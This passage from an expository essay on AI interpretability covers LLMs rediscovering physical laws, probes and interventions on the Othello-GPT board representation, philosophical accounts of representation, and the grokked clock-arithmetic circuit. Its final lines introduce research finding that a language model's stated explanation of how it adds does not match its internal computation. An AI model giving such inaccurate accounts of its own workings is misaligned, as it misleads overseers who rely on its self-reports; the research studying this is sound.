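Anyone who thinks of multiplying by r² can do the rest on a pocket calculator. Most of the three language models' answers across five solar systems were poor, and a symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law, although the resulting formulas were simpler than those from the orbit network. King describes a much older program, BACON, which Patrick Langley and others developed to look for constant products and ratios in tables of numbers. It rediscovered forms of several well-known laws, and King values it for showing that part of scientific discovery can be broken down into explicit steps. The language models could presumably have carried out such steps, and Newton's law would have appeared many times in their training data, but they had to identify the problem as one about gravity.

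In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha set a harder problem that was closer to Kepler's. He simulated about 15,000 observations over 30 years from a planet like Earth, recording the directions of the sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star to a thousandth of a degree. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a very simple, almost geometrical explanation.

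The model worked on the problem for 67 minutes. It found the repeating periods and added one cycle to another to improve the fit, as ancient astronomers had done. Then it tried treating the motion of "Mars" as the sum of two circular motions, which amounts to having both planets circle the sun. It never replaced the circles with ellipses, and its final report contained little about Mars. When Panchekha told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and agreed that the data supported that answer. He concluded that the model had got as far as Copernicus but not Kepler.

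This was a single attempt by one model, and Kepler had an advantage over it because he knew that he was looking at planets and that his angles were directions in the sky. Panchekha admits that hiding this may have made the problem too difficult. But he had to disguise the problem somehow, because a model that recognised the solar system could have recalled the answer.

Other researchers avoid this problem by changing the laws of physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts language models in simulated rooms where one law differs from the usual physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asks models to find the laws of invented worlds, write those laws as a working program and explain them in words. Another language model marks the explanation. In one of these worlds, gravity is proportional to 1/r instead of 1/r². One model found this law and explained that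 it is the natural form of gravity in a two-dimensional world. The marker judged that the physics matched the true law precisely. The explanation is good, but it is also in textbooks, so the model may have recognised the law from its training data once the experimental data suggested it.

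## A network trained on Othello moves

The evidence about the Newtonian and Keplerian networks came only from probes, so it did not show whether either network uses the information the probes detected. Researchers have tested this in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. They decoded the board position from the network's activations, edited the activations to change a disc, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Their results make this network a good case for asking whether a network represents something or researchers read it in.

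### Learning from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

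In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next Othello move from a list of the moves so far. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C5 is next to C6. One version learned from championship games. Another, which most later work uses, learned from 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Because those moves were random, the second version could improve its predictions by learning which moves are legal, but not by learning how to win.

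On new games, the move that this network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another without the games that begin with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

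### Reading and editing the board

To tell which moves are legal, one needs to know where the discs are and who owns them. Whether a square is occupied is easy to work out, because its token has either appeared in the list or not. The colour of a disc is harder, since it may have changed several times. Li and colleagues trained probes to report from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The probes had these error rates at the layer where each did best on the trained network:

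| Probe | Trained network | Same layer with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 27.6% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 26.2% |

Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves in its activations, which is why the figures in the last column are better than 47 per cent. But the nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, could do little with that information, so most of its success with the trained network must be due to something the network had learned.

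*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Someone outside the room, who has never seen the board, calls out legal moves in your game of Othello. You go outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. You would naturally conclude that the caller is using the seeds. To make sure, you could swap one seed for the other kind and listen to the next call.

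Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the network. They altered its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated this at several layers because later layers could otherwise partly restore the original position.

Suppose a game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If a researcher changes D4 from black to white in the network's activations, the network should stop predicting C4, because that move would no longer trap a black disc. It should still predict C6 and E6, and should add B6, D6 and F6. The network can't have learned this answer from a game, because after the first move black always has four discs and white has one.

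To score each edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and added up the moves wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 edits that produced possible positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. Over another 1,000 that produced positions no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

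### One position in two vocabularies

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network and found a linear one. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe at the best layer classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75.0 per cent when the labels were black, white and empty.

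If white answers C5 with C6, the disc on D5 turns white again. The two vocabularies describe the position like this:

| Square | After C5, white to move | After C6, black to move |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D4 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs |
| C6 | empty | white, theirs |

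White's move adds one disc and changes the colour of one other. If discs are instead labelled "mine" and "theirs", the captured disc on D5 is the only old disc whose label stays the same. These labels simplify the rules, though they seem an awkward way to keep records. A single rule covers both players' legal moves, because a new disc must always trap "theirs" against "mine", whereas colour labels require one rule for black and another for white.

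A little algebra shows why the linear probe failed with colours. Let q be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let s be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when q × s is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can't multiply q by s. It can only calculate

aq + bs + c

and answer "black" if the total is positive. A disc is black if q and s are both 1 or both −1, so a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Adding them together shows that c must be positive. A disc is white if q and s differ, so a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be negative, which means that c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both requirements.

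The probe can still recognise the empty squares, about 53 per cent of the total, and guess the colours of the rest. It would then be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, so Li and colleagues were able to read the colours from the same activations.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The edited network made an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, which gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 if the predictions had stayed the same.

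### Whether the researchers found the board or fitted it

Researchers tried one set of labels with a linear probe, got poor results, and then tried another. This is a reason for suspicion, because someone who can keep inventing labels can find almost anything in almost any object, as in the example of the rock.

But the new labels were not tailored to the data, because a single rule turns colours into "mine" and "theirs" by swapping the labels every other move, whereas the key for the rock needed a new entry for every minute. Nanda and colleagues used weights that Li and colleagues had already published, so whatever the new probe detected was in the network before anyone described it that way. They also found supporting evidence without using probes. In a transformer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads in this network attended only to moves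 by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves.

The finding has also held up in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven kinds of language model trained on the game all learned the layout of the board and similar features.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The directions that linear probes found for the two games at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After a single rotation the similarity was 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68. The network had learned the same structure separately for each set of tokens.

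A different worry is that a powerful probe might do the work itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues used. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the danger. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of a language model, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to report it. The language model could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

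| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the nonlinear probe also does well with random ones, so it might have memorised the real tags in the same way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this test that success with random tags can come only from the probe and not from the network's activations.

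Li and colleagues used a different control. They gave the probe its real task but trained it on a network with random weights, to test whether it could work out the board from a scrambled record of the moves. It could not do this accurately. A control task would instead test how much the probe can memorise. For Othello, one could assign a random pattern of discs to each of the 60 possible latest moves and train the probe to report the pattern. A nonlinear probe might well succeed, but this would be less worrying than it is for English, where a probe can memorise the tags of common words because they recur constantly. A probe can't memorise the boards of games it has never seen. The linear result removes most of the remaining worry, because a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is not enough to follow captures through a game.

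The researchers still chose what to look for. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", and they imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a unit whose value is the square of a distance. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of distance squared. The two ways of labelling Othello pieces, as black and white or as mine and theirs, are related in a similar way. Which seems natural depends partly on the person describing the network, but it is a fact about the network that only one can be read off with a weighted sum.

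### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues gave Othello networks the test they had used on orbits and the counter game, this time fine-tuning them on random labels for boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training before the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time.

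Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same moves. Suppose a line of four squares at the edge of the board is "empty, theirs, theirs, mine". The player to move can play on the empty square. She still could if the third square were "mine", so a network that only has to predict legal moves can sometimes get that disc wrong and still predict correctly. Consistent with this, the transformer's second score was lower for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for pairs with different legal moves (0.63). The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. Networks with a design called Mamba often produced boards that contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

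This counts against the claim that the network thinks in terms of the board, but the test is too strict in one respect. If a network records each square separately, two boards that differ by one disc will have similar activations, and a network with little training on the new task will tend to give them the same label, which the test counts as a failure to distinguish boards. That doesn't explain the first score, though, since the same board should get the same label however the players reached it. Perhaps the fine-tuned network was also relying on other information in its activations, such as which discs had just changed colour. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read this information.

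Vafa and colleagues also report a more favourable result. They trained networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the whole board and not only on the legal moves. The transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. Its earlier training had evidently given it information about the board that helped with the new task.

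Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the network doesn't always need a complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read every square correctly. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so shortcuts may be enough. But editing the board in the second half of a game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

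The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and others, in which the network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault.

Vafa and colleagues also cite research that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello network, meaning many small rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. This is mainly evidence about how the network works out the position. The network could still represent the board, just as a person could keep a board up to date using a hundred rules of thumb.

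Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state that generates the data, and Othello-GPT has one by that definition. Vafa and colleagues set a stricter standard, that the network should approach new tasks in terms of that state, and Othello-GPT mostly fails to meet it.

### What gives the network's states their meaning

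The probes and interventions show that the network contains a structure matching the board and uses it. Whether this structure represents the board, and so could represent a disc incorrectly, depends on what representation is.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan derives meaning from function, and function from history. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction of nectar because, in the past, bees that followed such dances found food when there was nectar there. If there is no nectar in that direction today, the dance is wrong, even though the bee's muscles obey the laws of physics.

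In Othello-GPT, later layers use what earlier layers produce, much as bees in the hive use the dance. Gradient descent strengthened the activity that marks D4 as "theirs" because predictions improved when it matched the disc on D4. On Millikan's account, this activity therefore has the function of matching the disc and is wrong when it fails to match. Nothing selected Mars's orbit for its results, so Mars cannot be in a wrong position.

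Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also bases meaning on function, and explicitly includes functions that a system acquires by learning from feedback. Shea asks which relation between a system's inner states and the world explains how the system succeeds at its task. Othello-GPT's task is to predict legal moves, and it succeeds because its inner states match the discs on the board. The interventions are good evidence for this, because changing an inner state changes the predictions to fit the altered board.

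Both accounts need a precise description of what the states represent. Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. Its brain state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". In Othello, the state for D4 might mean "there is an opponent's disc on D4", or only "the legal moves are those that such a disc would allow". The first reading is better overall, with discs represented as mine or yours rather than black or white. The harmless mistakes that Vafa and colleagues found seem to favour the second, since training scored only the predicted moves. But a mistake about D4 that makes no difference now can lead to an illegal prediction several moves later, and over 20 million games such mistakes would add up.

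*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives some evidence that later moves matter. It compares an ordinary Othello network with one trained "myopically", so that its computation at each move serves only the next prediction. Probes found the board much less clearly in the myopic network. But that network was also worse at predicting moves, and the paper calls for more experiments before firm conclusions are drawn.

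Even if the states can be wrong, it may be hard to detect an error. Cao and colleagues found that, as a game goes on, the total probability the ordinary network gives to illegal moves rises, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58, and the board that probes read from it becomes less accurate. When a reading is wrong, the error might be in the probe rather than the network. Researchers could check this by seeing which board the network's predictions fit. If the probe reads D4 as "mine", the disc is really "theirs", and the network predicts moves that would be legal only if it were "mine", then the error is in the network and is the kind that the interventions produce on purpose.

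Someone who shares Searle's view could reply that the standard of correctness still comes from people, because they chose the training task. This is true of the predictions, but people did not train the network to keep a record of the board. The record developed because it improved the predictions, much as the bee's dance came to have a meaning through natural selection, without anyone intending it.

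A more serious difficulty for Millikan is that how the network works now depends on its weights, not on how it got them. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the resulting network would produce the same results under every probe and intervention. On her account, its states would represent nothing, because they had never been useful. This coincidence will never happen, but many philosophers think that what a state represents should not depend on past events that make no difference to what it does now.

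Frances Egan avoids this problem by separating a mechanism's mathematics from what people say the mathematics is about. Her best-known example is a theory of vision in which cells calculate a certain function of the light reaching the eye. In our world, the function helps to locate the edges of objects, so scientists say the cells represent edges. In a world with very different light, the same cells would calculate the same function, but scientists would describe them differently. Egan calls this kind of description a gloss. It helps people see how the calculation contributes to a task that interests them, but it isn't part of the mechanism.

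Her account fits several features of the Othello case. The network trained on random games had no contact with a physical board, since a program generated the games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* points out that a convention connects each token with a square. If the same tokens had recorded a sequence of railway signals that obeyed the same rules, the network would be identical, and researchers would say it represented signals. The label "mine" is also an interpretation, because the network isn't on either side, and "belongs to whoever moves next" would be more neutral.

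A gloss still has to fit the mechanism. Egan can accept that the network contains 64 quantities, each with three possible values, that these quantities change as the rules of Othello require, and that the network's predictions depend on them. On her view, researchers discovered all of this and added only the description in terms of discs.

Egan thinks a state can be wrong about D4 only relative to the gloss, while Millikan and Shea think it can be wrong whether or not anybody is interested in Othello. The training process gives some support to each side. The program scored every prediction against the next move in the list before any researcher looked for a board, so the standard for predictions did not depend on an interpreter's gloss. But the program never compared the state for D4 with a disc. That state can be wrong independently of the gloss only if it inherits a standard from the predictions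 it helps to produce, as Millikan and Shea believe it does.

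## A small network that learns clock arithmetic

Nobody has traced every step by which the Othello network finds legal moves. Researchers have traced more of the method used by a smaller network that only adds numbers. Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow most of that method, so people who disagree about whether the network understands addition can still agree on much of what it does.

### Adding by turning

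A five-hour drive that starts at 9 o'clock ends at 2. The sum is 14, and because the clock starts again after 12, we subtract 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other number in place of 12.

On a clock face, a full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so there is no need to subtract 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees clockwise from the top and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

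A neural network has no hands to turn, but it can get the same result by multiplying and adding. If a clock hand is one unit long, the cosine of its angle is the height of its tip above the centre, and the sine is the distance of the tip to the right. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the combined hand:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

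For 9 o'clock, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock, they are −0.866 and 0.5. The combined cosine is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5, or 0.5, and the combined sine is (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5, or 0.866. A hand whose tip is 0.5 above the centre and 0.866 to the right points to 2 o'clock.

The network has to give every possible answer a score, and its prediction is the answer with the highest one. A third identity provides suitable scores, where c is the angle of the candidate answer:

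cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The score for 2 o'clock is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866, which is 1, the highest possible. The scores for 1 and 3 o'clock are 0.866, and the score for 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, is −1.

On a single clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so it would only just win. Using several clocks that run at different speeds helps. If each hour moves the hand 52/113 of a turn, an answer that is off by one scores −0.97, but an answer that is off by 13 scores 0.99. If we add up the scores from five clocks, with speeds of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer gets 5, an answer that is off by one gets about −2, and an answer that is off by 13 gets about 1.5.

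### From memorising to adding

These five speeds come from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, described by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Each number was a token, and nothing in the tokens indicated which numbers were large or small. The researchers trained the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30 per cent) and tested it on the rest.

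The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run when they went on holiday.

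To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves much as one might break a chord into notes. Out of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the numbers that represented the tokens, and the later parts of the network used just five of them. These frequencies are the speeds of the clocks. The researchers then looked at what the final weights read from the network's 512 hidden units. For the clock with speed 14, the main part of one reading was

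44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b

where a and b are the angles on that clock. If the two coefficients were equal, this would be an exact multiple of cos(a + b). A multiple of cos(a + b) accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the reading, and the corresponding figures for the other clocks were 96 or 97 per cent.

The final weights take ten such readings, a cosine and a sine for each of the five clocks. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network needed them by removing them, and in a separate test by removing everything else. They measured the loss, which is close to zero if the network gives almost all the probability to the right answer:

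| What the final weights received | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten readings | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten readings | 5.27 |

Without the ten readings, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. With only the ten readings, it did slightly better than the intact network. So besides fitting the network's answers, in Quine's sense, the identities show researchers which parts of the network they can remove without harm.

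The network learned the general method gradually, although its improvement on new sums looked like a sudden insight. Nanda and colleagues found this by applying similar tests to earlier stages of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies made little difference to the network's performance on the training sums, so it was relying on memory. Over the next 8,000, removing them did more and more damage, although the intact network's accuracy hardly changed. It was already building the clocks but still had the memorised answers, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise that hampered the general method. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when the network shed those answers.

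The network dropped its memorised sums because of weight decay, a penalty for large weights that the researchers included in the training. Five clocks need smaller weights than thousands of memorised sums, so using the clocks reduced the penalty. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

### Two methods or one

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention so that the two numbers always got equal weight. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to average the two positions instead of adding the angles.

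If the hands of a 12-hour clock point to 9 and 5, the point halfway between their tips lies towards 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock, which is the sum of 9 and 5. Hands at 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and the point halfway between their tips lies towards 1, on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices, so the researchers called this the Pizza method. They called the other method the Clock.

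The Pizza method fails when the hands point in opposite directions. The midpoint for 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint for 11 and 5, but the first sum is 2 and the second is 4. The score for each answer therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the hands move apart:

|cos((a − b) / 2)| × cos(a + b − c)

In one network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and compared the scores each produced with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A single circle gave the right answer for only a third of the sums, but three circles together got 91 per cent right because they had different weak spots. When the researchers gradually restored ordinary attention across a series of networks, the main method changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock.

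Many networks did neither. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, by their strict standard. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies to support its claim that circles are a robust regularity in networks that learn modular addition, but the regularity evidently has many exceptions.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a description that covers both methods. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that one can sometimes identify a number from its remainders. For example, the sum of 9 and 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only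 2 is on both lists.

This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime. But a hidden unit tuned to one frequency is active for a range of answers close together on that clock, and units tuned to another frequency are active for a different range. The right answer is where all the ranges overlap. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this in several kinds of network. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

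This description leaves out how each network combines the two numbers. Two shops can follow the same rule of serving customers in order of arrival but work differently, one with a queue and the other with numbered tickets. Someone who wants to predict the effect of altering a particular weight will need the more detailed description.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the details are nearly the same. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a given frequency, the inputs to the first hidden units formed the same filled disc in both networks. Such a disc results from adding the positions of two clock hands rather than their angles. They found similar results in hundreds of other networks and concluded that the Clock method, as Zhong and colleagues had defined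 it, does not occur naturally.

This weakens the claim that the network uses the trigonometric identities. The pattern in the readings from the hidden units shows that they deliver something close to cos(a + b). It doesn't show that they got there by multiplying cosines, because the identity is true however the network arrives at cos(a + b). There is at least one other route. Zhong and colleagues point out that

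|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

for any angle t, so a network can average the hands and then roughly double the angle using only absolute values, which are easy for its hidden units to compute. Nanda and colleagues did find direct signs of multiplication, since products of sines and cosines fitted most of the units well. But the evidence for what the network computes is stronger than the evidence for how. McCracken and colleagues also list open questions, such as how many hidden units each frequency needs, and they find it striking that such questions remain for a kind of arithmetic that mathematicians have understood for 1,500 years.

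Similar arithmetic appears in larger systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a network that generates an image of the answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary addition in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which goes round like a clock but also moves forward, so it can encode a number's size as well as its place in a cycle. They argue, with support from interventions, that the models add by a version of the Clock method.

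### What the network lacks

Whichever account of the details is right, the network has no concept of a cosine. Its only inputs are pairs of the 113 number tokens followed by an equals sign, and its only outputs are scores for the 113 possible answers. It can't use a cosine to work out the height of a tree, and unlike a language model, it can't be asked how it adds. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls the method completely understandable, meaning that researchers can understand it.

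The network also learns very little about numbers. If we multiply every number on a 12-hour clock by 5 and reduce the results modulo 12, 9 stays as 9, 5 becomes 1, and 2 becomes 10. The sum 9 + 5 = 2 then turns into 9 + 1 = 10, which is also correct, and every other sum stays correct too. For 113 there are 111 such relabellings, and McCracken and colleagues use them to show that units with different frequencies behave alike. A learner therefore can't work out from a table of sums which token is 1. The network can add 5 and 1 correctly, but it can't learn from the sums that 6 is the next number after 5, which a child learns before learning to add.

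### Three kinds of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz nevertheless use this network as their main example of the highest kind of understanding in a neural network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the network connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, other languages or pictures. When they set the activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge.

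State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also track a changing situation, as the Othello network tracks the board.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them. Beckmann and Queloz say a network achieves it when it stops relying on memorised cases and develops a compact circuit that produces them all. They argue that the addition network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. Its circuit relies on facts of geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle, and gives the right answers for sums that were not in the training data.

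They call this understanding crystallised because the circuit doesn't change after training. A system with fluid understanding could also find a new principle when given a new kind of problem. They don't claim the addition network can do this.

The three kinds are supposed to form a hierarchy, but the addition network fits it awkwardly. Each number has only one token, so the network has no different appearances of 5 to connect, yet it is supposed to have reached the top level. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network connects different ways of making the same sum. The pairs 6 and 7, 4 and 9, and 55 and 71 all add to 13 modulo 113, and the network gives them nearly the same ten readings.

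### Whether compactness matters

One might object that compactness is only something researchers like. A compact circuit is easier to study and makes a better explanation, but that doesn't mean the network understands more by having one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression but note that a zip file doesn't obviously provide more understanding than the original file. Beckmann and Queloz count weight decay as a sign that the network pursues simplicity, but the researchers who trained the network chose that penalty, so any pursuit of simplicity was theirs.

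Beckmann and Queloz have a good answer to part of this. A list of the 3,830 training sums contains no answers to the other 8,939, and the circuit gets almost all of those right, regardless of which explanations people prefer. But this is a reason to value generalisation, which is different from compactness. McCracken and colleagues describe simple networks that use every possible frequency, which for addition modulo 59 means 29. Networks that have another layer, or that learn their own representation of the numbers, usually use only a handful. Both kinds can generalise, and using every frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones by the widest margin. It would be odd to say that a network using 29 frequencies understands addition less well than one using five.

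Compactness can also depend on the method of analysis. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all the frequencies at once, and researchers took this as a sign that the networks used a different method that was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used the wrong transform. Take multiplication modulo 7. The powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 4 and 5 are the fourth and fifth powers of 3, we can multiply them by adding the exponents on a clock with six hours. The sum is 9, which becomes 3, and the third power of 3 is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. An analysis of the network in terms of these exponents found that only a few frequencies stood out and that the network was adding on clocks.

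The network's weights were the same under both analyses, but the network became intelligible only when someone found the right transform. We would expect this from de Regt and Dieks's relational account of intelligibility. It also suggests that it is safest to treat compactness as a mark of a real pattern, as Dennett did, and that deciding whether a system understands requires a separate argument.

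### Slide rules, dials and brass wheels

A slide rule multiplies in much the same way. Its scales are marked so that distances correspond to logarithms, and sliding one scale along another adds the distances. Beckmann and Queloz contrast the addition network with a slide rule that adds ordinary lengths, and say the network found a smarter way. But we could make a circular slide rule for addition modulo 113 from two cardboard dials, each with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 55 and 71, we turn the inner dial until its 0 is next to 55 on the outer one, then read the outer number next to the inner dial's 71, which is 13.

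Few people would say that two cardboard dials understand addition, yet the dials meet most of the conditions that Beckmann and Queloz apply to the network. They rely on a fact about circles, bring all 12,769 sums under one principle, and contain no list of answers. An intervention would also have a predictable effect. If we moved the mark for 71 one place clockwise, every sum that used it as the second number would be wrong by one.

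The network does its own adding, whereas the dials need a user to turn them and read off the answer. A mechanical calculator also does its own adding. In the machine that Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s, each digit has a wheel with ten positions. Turning a wheel from 0 by seven places and then by five leaves it at 2, and a lever moves the next wheel on by one. The wheel adds modulo 10 by rotation, and no user has to line up scales. If doing the addition were enough for understanding, the wheel would understand addition modulo 10.

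A better candidate for the difference is how each device got its method. Pascal knew how to add before he made the wheels, whereas the network arrived at its circles by gradient descent on examples, without anyone putting them in. Beckmann and Queloz's definition includes this history, since it requires the network to discover the circuit and give up its memorised cases. The difference is a matter of degree, because people also choose a network's design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks that researchers restricted in advance to favour circular solutions, expecting the networks to skip the long period of memorising.

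Appealing to the network's history raises the same difficulty here as it did for Millikan's account of meaning, because a network with the same weights but a different past could do exactly the same things. If discovering the method deserves credit, part of that credit belongs to the training program, because the finished network has the method but not the means of finding it.

If understanding is an ability, it is simpler to say that the network and the brass wheel have the same narrow ability and little else. According to Hills, someone who understands must be able to draw a variety of inferences, and the network draws only one kind. A larger system might draw more kinds. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix in their language models also plays a part in subtraction and, to some extent, in multiplication and division.

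Researchers could test the small network for a wider ability by retraining it briefly on subtraction. Subtracting a number on a clock means turning the hand the other way, which changes only the sign of the number's sine. If the network learned subtraction from far fewer examples than an untrained network needs, it would probably be reusing its circles. The cardboard dials can also subtract, but only because the person using them knows to read them in reverse.

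## A language model that adds one way and explains another

Unlike the small network, a language model will answer in plain English when asked how it adds. If its answers were reliable, the model could observe its own workings, and researchers would not be the only ones able to understand them. Researchers at Anthropic compared one such answer with the activity inside the model, and the two did not match.

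### Two paths to 95

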